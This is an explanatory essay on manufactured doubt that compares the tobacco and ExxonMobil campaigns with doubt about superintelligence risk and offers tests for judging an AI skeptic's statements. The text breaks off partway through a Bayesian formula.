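# Manufactured doubt about AI risk: how to recognize it, how to answer it, and how to spare honest skeptics

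## What manufactured doubt is and how the tobacco industry made it

Manufactured doubt is doubt about a risk, organized or paid for by companies or political groups because they gain if nobody acts on the risk. The best documented case is the American cigarette makers' campaign, from 1953 until the late 1990s, against the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers have since traced similar campaigns by coal, sugar, pesticide and oil companies.

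The debate about artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same suspicion. Suppose someone with good credentials tells an interviewer that superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans in all major respects, is nothing to worry about. People who study superintelligence disagree about whether anyone will build it and whether it would be beneficial or catastrophic. They also disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many domains, which many of them see as a step towards superintelligence. On a question this open, a flat dismissal may be an honest view or one that somebody paid for, and the listener can rarely tell which from the words alone.

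In 2018, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued that AI companies might one day copy the cigarette makers. He distinguished intellectual skepticism, which people voice to understand a matter better, from politicized skepticism, which they voice in public to achieve something else, such as the defeat of a bill. Because the terms describe motives, a single remark can be both. A chemist at a cigarette company in 1955, for example, might sincerely have found the animal experiments weak and also have wanted to keep their job. Manufactured doubt is politicized skepticism that someone with a stake in inaction organizes or pays for.

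*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) separates the manufacturers of doubt, who shape the message, from its perpetuators, who pass it on, often without knowing where it came from. Its definition of manufactured doubt is narrower than the one above because it requires the deliberate misrepresentation of "knowable facts". That definition fits cigarettes well, but it fits a technology that does not yet exist less well, since many of the facts in dispute are not yet knowable.

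Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) uses "misinformation" for false or inaccurate information, whatever the intent, and "disinformation" for misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Manufactured doubt often contains disinformation, but it can also consist largely of true sentences that together leave a false impression. The cigarette makers' first major advertisement came close to fitting this second description.

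### The tobacco strategy

The tobacco strategy is to present the science of a risk as unsettled so that a profitable product escapes regulation. Its standard history is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. They point out that doubt, as curiosity and healthy skepticism, drives science forward but also leaves it open to misuse. Every finding leaves some unanswered questions, and anyone can take these out of context to make the whole subject look undecided.

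By late 1953 the cigarette makers needed a way to cast doubt on the evidence against smoking. Surgeons had linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, larger studies followed in 1950, and newspapers were now reporting experiments on mice. *Conspiring to Fight Science* reports that on December 14, 1953, the heads of almost every major American cigarette manufacturer met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to fight the evidence through public relations. The rest of their campaign was based on an idea from John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. He persuaded the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

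Three weeks later they bought a full page in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans, to publish the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954). Fourteen companies and trade associations signed it. The statement conceded that doctors "of professional standing" had done the mouse experiments. It then said that research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that there was no proof that cigarettes caused it, and that the statistics could apply equally to other aspects of modern life. The companies and associations said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and they promised to pay for research into the whole question under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

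Lung cancer has several causes, and some scientists in 1954 did find the evidence incomplete. But the signatories used these points misleadingly. They treated the lack of final proof as a reason for smokers to carry on, and they offered almost no evidence that cigarettes were safe. Some of the medical authorities the industry counted on its side thought the cancer hypothesis might have merit and only wanted more research.

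Meanwhile, the tobacco companies' own scientists were reporting internally that the evidence linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and the disease. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that, with one exception, everyone his party met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In public, a Philip Morris executive had declared in 1957 that there was not "one shred of conclusive evidence" for it.

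The promised research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It gave substantial funding to real scientists, but the companies chose its scientific advisory board and included nobody known to favor the cancer hypothesis. The board's chairman, the biologist Clarence Cook Little, testified in a 1960 trial that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved it to be carcinogenic. That reasoning kept the committee from doing the research that could have proved it. When a 1989 survey asked the council's grantees whether their work had anything to do with the health effects of smoking, one in six said yes. Philip Morris's director of research had said in 1970 that the industry wanted "evidence which we believe denies the allegation that cigarette smoking causes disease".

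The most famous document of the campaign is a 1969 proposal, from the files of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, for putting defensive editorial text into cigarette advertisements. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces its central lines. Its author, whose identity remains uncertain, wrote "Doubt is our product" and called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and the way to establish a controversy. The US Surgeon General had officially declared smoking a hazard five years earlier, so the scientific argument was largely over. The proposal could work without reopening that argument among scientists, because believing that the experts were divided gave smokers a reason to put off quitting and legislators a reason to wait.

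To create a controversy, the tobacco industry needed people to argue its side, preferably people who did not work for a cigarette company. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 works on corporate influence over science and found that companies in many industries recruit, fund and train outside experts as trusted voices, often while hiding the connection. A company can look for scientists who already hold a convenient opinion, fund their work and leave them alone, so it seldom needs to bribe anyone. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* and note that the scientists can be completely sincere. The tobacco companies also promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and studies showing this drew attention away from cigarettes.

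Reporters did much to spread the industry's doubt. American journalists had learned to quote both sides of a dispute, and until 1987 a federal rule, the Fairness Doctrine, required broadcasters to air contrasting views on controversial issues. Industry representatives appealed to both the custom and the rule. When a news story quotes one paid skeptic and one mainstream researcher, the profession looks evenly split. Demands for balance could also be staged. After *The New York Times* reported on research by Stanton Glantz and William Parmley, who had estimated that secondhand smoke killed 37,000 Americans a year through heart disease, several members of the Tobacco Institute's secret Scientific Witness Program wrote to protest that the paper had printed no reply, without disclosing their membership.

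The tobacco industry may not have invented these methods. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) traces many of them to the Sugar Research Foundation of the 1940s, whose scientific director, Robert Hockett, later worked for the tobacco industry's research committee. If that is right, people who knew how to use the methods took them from one industry to another from the start.

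### Acid rain and global warming

The tobacco industry's strategy spread to other debates. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, find one "Deny and Delay Playbook" in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and they quote two statements from it that make the same argument. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" about smoking. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

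Some of the people were the same too, and *Merchants of Doubt* centers on them. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, directed a medical research program for R.J. Reynolds from 1979. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. Another founder, William Nierenberg, had just chaired a review of acid rain for the Reagan White House. Singer sat on that panel and wrote an appendix questioning whether cutting sulfur emissions would be worth the cost. The Marshall Institute then turned to the climate. According to Goldberg and Vandenberg, its members gave the White House a report in which they blamed the sun for rising temperatures and left out the graphs that did not support this, and cabinet members praised it.

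Oreskes and Conway attribute these men's conduct more to ideology than to money. The men had spent the Cold War building weapons, and they saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Their case makes it harder to sort skeptics into honest and paid, because a physicist may sincerely hate regulation, bend the evidence for that reason and accept an industry's support, all at once. A reader who checks only for payments will miss some of the politicized skepticism in the record, and will miss more by checking only for insincerity.

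In 2015, journalists obtained internal ExxonMobil documents showing that the oil company's scientists had warned of global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil denied suppressing anything, pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists, and challenged the public to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They compared 187 documents, including internal memos, scientific papers and "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of editorials) from *The New York Times*. They recorded whether each one acknowledged that global warming is real and human-caused or cast doubt on it.

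Uncertainty is a normal part of science, so the two researchers excused doubt that was reasonable when a document was written. In documents from 1990 or earlier, they excused doubt that the world was warming, and in documents from 1995 or earlier, doubt that humans were the cause. Those were the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, first reached each conclusion. After this adjustment, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents that took a position acknowledged human-caused warming. Of the advertorials, 12% acknowledged it and 81% expressed doubt.

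ExxonMobil objected that the study failed to distinguish Exxon from Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. It said Exxon had done much of the science, while Mobil had placed the older advertisements. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched a much larger set of 1,448 advertisements. They replied that Mobil had also taken part in mainstream climate research before the merger, and that the merged company had continued to publish doubt. In a 2000 advertorial, ExxonMobil dismissed a US government climate assessment as resting on "unreliable models". The larger sample lowered the share of advertorials expressing doubt somewhat, to 28 of 39 (72%) for 1989 to 2004.

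| Kind of document | Number that took a position | Number that acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications, not peer-reviewed | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials, 1989 to 2004 | 39 | 8 (21%) |

The numbers are small, especially for the internal documents, and doubting advertorials make up only about half over the full period from 1972 to 2009, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Most of the internal documents are older than the advertorials, so the company's scientists accepted human-caused warming on weaker evidence than was available when its advertisers doubted it.

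The wording of the advertisements resembled the tobacco industry's. In "Reset the Alarm", a 1997 advertorial quoted in *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, Mobil called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" that could wreck economies. Yet the company's scientists had been fairly good at reducing the uncertainty. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 temperature projections that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003, 12 of them from models built or run in-house, with what happened. Depending on the test, 63% to 83% were accurate. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, the same, within the margin of error, as that of independent scientists.

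A company spokesman said in the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* that the company's understanding had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community". That is true and close to what the study found, but it doesn't explain why the advertisements did not change as that understanding did. Two of the study's three authors disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. A reader may discount their choice of words for that reason, but the documents are public and others can repeat the count.

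ExxonMobil published much of its climate science in journals, where few voters would read it, and its doubts in a newspaper. So a company can manufacture doubt without hiding its research. But a mismatch between one department's papers and another's advertisements does not by itself show that the people who approved the advertisements knew they were misleading. Such knowledge is harder to prove, and American courts have examined it most fully in the case of tobacco.

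### What it took to prove deceit

In September 1999 the US Department of Justice sued the major cigarette companies and two of their joint organizations in *United States v. Philip Morris*. It used the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 law that Congress wrote to fight organized crime. The government had to prove a scheme to defraud, which meant showing that the companies had made misleading statements on matters important to smokers, had intended to deceive, and had acted together through a common enterprise over many years. Proof that they had been wrong about smoking, or even reckless, was not enough. To obtain an order against them, the government also had to show that they were likely to do it again.

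Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for about nine months in 2004 and 2005. In August 2006 she found for the government in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. Most of it compares what the companies' executives and scientists wrote to one another with what the companies told the public in the same years about lung cancer, addiction, "light" cigarettes and secondhand smoke. In May 2009 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict and most of the remedies. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected their part in a scientific debate, and that a corporation cannot intend to deceive unless some particular person in it does. The appeals judges replied that the Constitution does not protect fraud, and that Kessler could conclude from the evidence that executives had known the statements were false.

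The remedies were modest. The courts ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, but an earlier ruling had barred the government from recovering their past profits. The 1998 settlement between the industry and the states had already dissolved three industry research bodies. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that Kessler forbade the companies to rebuild them in another form.

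None of this could have happened without the industry's own files. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) describes how they became public. A leak in 1994 released a few thousand documents, and the 1998 settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states released millions more. The verdict came 52 years after the "Frank Statement". The European Environment Agency observes that outsiders have no comparable record for most industries. Anyone who must judge a doubt while the policy question is still open will almost always lack the kind of proof that convinced Kessler, and should claim correspondingly less.

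### Features common to the cases

Goldberg and Vandenberg identified 28 tactics by comparing the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute with its associates. All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and tried to influence government. Legg and colleagues found five broad strategies that recur across eight industries, including alcohol, gambling and pharmaceuticals.

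These lists have a weakness for anyone who wants to use them as a test. The researchers drew them up from organizations with a known record of distorting science and did not check how often honest ones do the same things. Honest groups plainly do some of them. Campaigners for public health exaggerate, scientists hold one-sided conferences, and everybody looks for reputable supporters. Goldberg and Vandenberg say as much, and they advise weighing the tactics by seriousness and looking for several together. With that caution, the tobacco and fossil fuel cases share six features:

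- A company or industry profits from a product and would lose money if governments acted on its risks. Every regulated business meets this condition, so it justifies a closer look and nothing more.
- The group argues mainly from what scientists have not yet proved. It asks for more research before any rule and says little about what evidence would be enough.
- Respected people carry the message, sometimes with credentials from another field, and the audience does not learn who funds or selects them.
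- The group addresses voters, journalists and officials more than researchers, and it lobbies against specific rules at the same time.
- It picks out favorable data and treats small flaws in unwelcome studies as fatal.
- Its own staff write something different in private. This is the strongest sign of deceit, and usually the last to come to light.

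## Why AI was expected to attract manufactured doubt

Historians later reconstructed the tobacco and oil campaigns, largely from files the companies never meant to publish. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Baum tried to anticipate such a campaign. He asked whether anyone was already using doubt about superintelligence for political ends, what would lead companies to do it on a large scale, and how well it would work. Most of his answers can be tested against events up to December 2026.

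He took no side on the risk itself. He left open that the skeptics could be right that nobody will build superintelligence, that it will turn out to be harmless, or that the problem can wait. A reader can therefore accept his forecast about the politics and still agree with the skeptics about the technology. He also thought politicized doubt might do some good, because a government can respond to a real danger with a harmful regulation, and doubt about the danger might help block it. But he worried more about harm, since earlier campaigns had tended to cause it.

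### The hints in 2018

Baum found mostly honest argument. The skeptics ran no advertising campaigns, published much of their case in peer-reviewed journals and seldom attacked their opponents personally. One exception was the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher concerned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, but apologized in a postscript, which the fiercest climate skeptics do not do. Still, Baum saw hints of politics among academics, public intellectuals and company executives.

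He gave most weight to the academics, whose motive goes back to the "AI winters", periods when the field lost funding and interest. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that soon failed. In 1973 a critical review, the Lighthill report, led the British Science Research Council to cut its support sharply, and enthusiasm collapsed again in the late 1980s. Most of the field turned to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and many researchers came to see talk of superintelligence as hype that could cause another winter. A researcher who thinks this way has a reason to dismiss superintelligence in public whether or not it is possible.

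In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Bentley wrote that large claims about AI attract publicity, investment and new regulations, and that when AI then disappoints, the investment dries up and "Another AI Winter destroys progress". That fear gives AI researchers a motive to cast doubt on such claims. Baum pointed out that the motive should weaken during a boom, when researchers have no trouble finding work, and by that logic it should be weaker still in 2026. But Bentley also complained that "regulation stifles innovation", and that concern does not depend on a bust. Researchers who share it have more reason to speak up now that legislators are writing bills about AI.

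Baum singled out the psychologist Steven Pinker among public intellectuals. Like some prominent climate skeptics, Pinker was a senior scholar with a large audience and a background in another subject. A close analysis had found his remarks on superintelligence flawed and poorly informed. One critic proposed that Pinker was protecting a story in which science and technology bring progress, which a catastrophe caused by technology would undermine.

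The executives were Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, both of whom had expressed skepticism about superintelligence. One observer suggested that Zuckerberg wanted people to believe that "software is always friendly and tame", because believing the opposite would be bad for business. Facebook was under pressure at the time for spreading fake news and influencing elections, so it had a reason to play down the dangers of computers in general.

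These hints are weak evidence of manufactured doubt. An academic protecting a field's reputation, or an author protecting a thesis about progress, voices politicized skepticism at most. Baum offered no evidence that anyone had organized or paid for it, so it did not amount to manufactured doubt. He also inferred the motives mainly from public statements, and he conceded that Pinker's were undocumented and that the reading of Zuckerberg might be conjecture. People on either side of the debate could invent similar motives for their opponents.

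### What would bring on a campaign

Companies rarely manufacture doubt unless their profits are at stake. In 2018 nobody knew how profitable AGI would be, and regulation of it was a remote prospect. In his institute's *October Newsletter* that year, Baum saw potential for much more politicized doubt, "especially if government regulation becomes a serious prospect".

In 2024 California legislators passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic harm. Casper and colleagues collected some of the objections. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. In the same year Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen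 Horowitz, argued against new rules because the discussion of AI's added risks still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". People in the AI industry have since also spent heavily on elections.

So doubt did grow louder when regulation came closer, as Baum had predicted. This is only weak evidence that the doubt was manufactured, because honest opponents of a bill also speak up only once the bill exists. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as a single camp.

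Baum had a stronger case that companies had the means to manufacture doubt. Baidu, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Uber all had AGI projects, and each could afford a campaign as large as any the tobacco industry ran. A campaign need not cost much by their standards. Philippe Grandjean, who studies how mercury damages the nervous system, reported that the tuna industry once spent $25 million on advertisements criticizing his work and that of others. That was more than he had received in grants for mercury research over his whole career.

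The industry also seemed at least partly inclined to manufacture doubt. A survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs found that they shared most of the views of American liberals but opposed government regulation. Employees of the AI companies gave mainly to the Democratic Party, while the companies themselves had begun to shift their donations towards the Republicans. Baum concluded that a company might run a campaign that the people building its AI would oppose. He compared this to the gap between the views of ExxonMobil's scientists and the claims in its advertisements.

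He expected companies to use different messages. One might play down the danger, another might advertise the benefits, and a third might praise its own safety work while raising doubts about its rivals', as carmakers can. A company might also deny that superintelligence is possible. That denial has become awkward for companies that raise money by promising to build it. Zuckerberg's company, now called Meta, has openly pursued superintelligence since 2025.

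### What might prevent one

Shareholders can press a public company to protect its profits by any means available. They had less power at Facebook and Alphabet, where the founders held most of the votes (Zuckerberg at Facebook, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet). Baum thought the founders might therefore resist a campaign, though he noted that leaders at both companies were already skeptics. Founder control was never a strong safeguard, because a founder whom nobody can overrule can also start a campaign. It also covers only Google DeepMind among the three laboratories at the center of the debate in 2026. In 2018, OpenAI was still a nonprofit and Anthropic did not exist.

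Baum found more comfort in his own earlier count. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017) identified 45 projects that were trying to build AGI, only two of which dismissed concerns about its risks. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum 2020) went back over those 45 projects and classed 13 as active on safety, four as moderate and two as dismissive, but could not identify a position for the other 26. The count is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the two dismissive projects were among only 19 whose positions could be identified.

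By 2020 the three researchers had found 72 active projects. Of the 34 with a known position, four were dismissive. The other 38 had no known position, which the researchers took as a sign of widespread neglect, although some projects may have worked on safety without publicizing it. The missing positions also make the survey a weaker guide to future campaigns, because a project with no public position has nothing to retract if its owner later finds it useful to spread doubt.

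In the 2017 survey, corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety, which counts against the idea that profit makes developers dismiss risk. The companies may have taken the risk more seriously or cared more about their image.

Baum had considered the second possibility, that a company might profess concern about superintelligence to escape regulation, much as a polluter advertises its love of nature (greenwashing). Some people already suspected AI technologists of this in 2018. The suspicion has since taken other forms. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is. But greenwashing is meant to keep regulators out, and by 2026 several leading companies were asking for more regulation.

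### Why the doubt might work better than it did for tobacco

Baum thought politicized doubt about superintelligence could be even more effective than doubt about cigarettes. He gave four reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

The experts on AI risk are often the people who would create it. Researchers with no stake in cigarettes did much of the work that linked smoking to cancer. Baum wrote that with AI, it is as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had studied its effect on health instead. Restrictions on AI would hurt many of the relevant experts and their employers, so he expected a "deep and enduring pool of highly persuasive skeptics". *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) makes a similar argument about conflicts of interest, with the same comparison to tobacco and oil, and adds that companies may fear legal liability.

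The conflict of interest is real. At NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were each among the 20 organizations with the most papers in 2023. Casper and colleagues report this and cite Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its money. In 2024, 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before any far-reaching AI regulation. Their article did not disclose that five of them, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to companies. It later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies.

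Yet the people building AI did not become the pool of skeptics that Baum foresaw. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science, for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn that AI might destroy humanity, and Bengio began campaigning about the danger the same year. LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he is not worried. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes these three and also employees who resigned to speak out. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

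These cases do not show what the typical AI engineer thinks, because Alexander chose them to support a thesis and an employee who sees no danger has no reason to resign over it. They do show a difference from tobacco, where company scientists who accepted the link with cancer put it in internal reports. Baum may have given part of the explanation in his other 2018 paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, where he observed that people in AI can also be motivated to believe in superintelligence. His example was the researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who says that his main goal since he was about 15 has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. People with such ambitions have little reason to deny that superintelligence is possible, and once they accept that it is, they have to think about whether it would be safe.

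Baum's second reason was that skepticism came naturally to the field, so a company would find plenty of doubters whom it did not have to pay. The skeptics he listed disagreed with one another about what was wrong with the worry:

- The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that humans cannot build superintelligence.
- Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars".
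- Etzioni thought it unlikely to arrive within 25 years.
- Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called it a distraction from the ways existing AI worsens inequality.
- The philosopher John Searle held that an unconscious machine could not decide to attack anyone.

Baum judged that most of the skeptics did not speak for an industry, but he warned that other people could use their sincere doubts dishonestly.

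Unpaid doubt has become less common since 2018. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers that Alexander cites, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. But independent skeptics remain, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster caused by AGI because there are no past cases to learn from. They advise policymakers not to act on speculative estimates, which is close to what Casado recommends as an investor. This similarity doesn't make their argument less honest, but it does mean that an investor can quote respected academics without having to hire any, as Baum described.

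Baum's third reason, that the uncertainty is hard to resolve, has held up best. Climate science rests partly on simple physics, such as the fact that greenhouse gases trap heat, which a laboratory experiment can demonstrate. Forecasts about superintelligence depend on the nature of intelligence, which nobody understands nearly as well. Researchers also cannot safely build a possibly catastrophic machine to see what it does. Baum therefore doubted that scholars would reach a consensus like the one on climate change. He added that some laws require strong evidence of harm before regulators may act, so anyone who can prolong the uncertainty can prevent regulation under those laws.

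The objections to SB 1047 took this form. Casper and colleagues reply that a very high standard of evidence can stop governments from passing the rules that would produce the evidence, such as requirements for companies to disclose what they know. They also point to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth mission after nine successes had made its engineers less attentive to warnings. But uncertainty about superintelligence is real, and an honest skeptic will mention it as often as a paid one.

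Baum's last reason was that some AI companies control what the public sees. Facebook distributes news, while Google, Baidu and Microsoft run search engines. Tobacco companies had to buy newspaper space and win over reporters, but an AI company with its own platform could change what it shows people. Baum presented this as a possibility to watch for, not as something the companies were doing, and it remains the least tested of his reasons. Chatbots give AI companies another way to influence the public, since people can now ask an AI company's product about the dangers of AI. But owning a platform does not determine what the owner will say on it. Elon Musk owns both an AI company and the social network X, and according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, he backed the call for a slowdown in September 2026.

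### What Baum missed

That call came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and in December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again asked for strict limits. Baum knew that some AI projects were outspoken about the danger, and he had foreseen that companies might profess concern to avoid regulation, but he did not consider that they might ask to be regulated.

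His model left out the companies' fear of one another. A cigarette maker only had to fear losing sales to its rivals, but an AI laboratory that believes in the risk also has to worry about what its competitors will build. If it slows down alone, it may fall behind without making anyone safer. A rule that binds every laboratory solves this problem. It may also shut out smaller competitors, which is why critics suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. On either explanation, a leading laboratory can want regulation for reasons that a tobacco company in 1954 did not have.

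Baum also expected politicized doubt to be aimed mainly at government officials, as it had been for tobacco and oil. In 2026 some of the most prominent doubt came from the government. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that fears of AI were overblown, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Neither Trump nor Congress rushed to answer the companies' request, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). An official may sincerely doubt the risk, or may express doubt for political reasons that didn't come from a company, such as wanting to stay ahead of China.

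The conditions that Baum described still exist. Investors, chipmakers and companies trying to catch up with the leaders can all lose money if governments slow AI down, and many of them are rich. Even at a laboratory whose head has asked for limits, other executives and shareholders may pay to defeat those limits. The AI industry no longer has a single shared interest, so anyone judging whether a particular doubt is manufactured has to look at who is speaking and who pays them.

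## How to sort a statement of doubt about AI risk

It helps to work out what a speaker doubts before asking who they are and who pays them. "I'm not worried about superintelligence" can mean that nobody will ever build it, that nobody will build it soon, that it will be harmless, that other problems matter more, or that a particular law would do no good. Each claim needs different evidence, and different people profit from each. A person can also hold one of these views and reject the rest. Someone who expects superintelligence to be a catastrophe may still think a certain bill is useless, and saying so isn't doubting the risk.

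### Which claim the speaker doubts

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed more than 30 objections in six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The list helps readers recognize an objection, but it is less useful for judging the person who raised it, because Yampolskiy prejudges some questions. For example, he classes the argument that most AI researchers are not worried as a "biased objection", though it is an appeal to expert opinion that could be right or wrong. He also adopts a definition of skeptics as people who dispute the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", a community that people who doubt the risk have little reason to join. It is safer to sort statements by the claim alone.

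A headline can make a doubt sound like a denial that superintelligence is possible. In October 2026 the French newspaper Libération published an interview with Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, under the headline "Superintelligence is science fiction" (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). When Cerf suggested that Jordan found the concept absurd, Jordan answered, "Not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term." He then said that no step in Geoffrey Hinton's argument for superintelligence was credible. That is a weaker claim than the one made by Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that humans cannot build superintelligence.

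In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people at the leading laboratories believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, doubts that date. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he told readers not to worry about that scenario, but added that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks.

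Yann LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen doubt the danger itself. Others held this doubt before the industry became as wealthy as it is now. In 2009 a panel of the main American scientific society for AI reported that its members were skeptical of both a large-scale loss of control and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors.

Other people doubt that the risk deserves priority. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of an apocalypse distracts from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument. They quote, among others, Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who distrusts the companies' warnings, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president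 of global affairs. Gebru and Clegg have almost opposite interests, so one can't infer a speaker's interest from this doubt alone.

Finally, a speaker may doubt that laws would help. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to technology startups. Someone who fears superintelligence could agree.

### What the speaker stands to gain

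A speaker's interest explains a doubt only if the doubt serves that interest, so money is a poor explanation for a doubt that would lose the speaker money. A laboratory that promises superintelligence gains if people think superintelligence is safe, but not if they think it is impossible. A company that sells a rival kind of AI may gain if people think today's models will not lead to advanced AI.

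It also matters whether the view or the interest came first, since an interest cannot have produced a view that the speaker already held. Jordan complained in 2019 that the term "artificial intelligence" would cause hysteria. Alexander applies the same test to people who warn of danger, noting that Dario Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. But passing the test does not explain why so many people are now hearing the view. The tobacco companies looked for scientists who already held convenient opinions, and those scientists would have passed it.

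A third check is to compare what the speaker tells investors with what they tell legislators. The comparison is fair only when both statements concern the same claim at about the same time. An executive can consistently tell investors that AI will transform the economy and tell senators that it won't kill anyone. But an executive who tells investors that superintelligence is three years away and tells senators that it is too remote to regulate is misleading at least one of the two groups.

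Good skeptics also answer objections. Marcus defended Coxon against false stories about his career and granted that some of what Coxon said was true. But a speaker who ignores the other side's arguments may not know them. Yampolskiy lists ignorance of the literature among the ordinary causes of skepticism, along with having heard only weak versions of the argument for AI risk. Failing to answer objections therefore counts more against the quality of the doubt than against the speaker's honesty.

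Hidden payment is the most serious finding, because listeners can't allow for a payment they don't know about. But only deliberate concealment suggests a campaign, since some people simply forget to disclose a grant. Judging motives is hard to avoid, despite some critics' objections, because anyone who relies on a speaker's word has already judged the speaker.

### What the speaker's word is worth

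When an expert says that AI is safe and gives no reasons, the statement is testimony. It counts as evidence only to the extent that the expert would have said something else if AI were not safe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation:

new odds that AI is safe = old odds × (probability of the statement if AI is safe ÷ probability of the statement if it is not)

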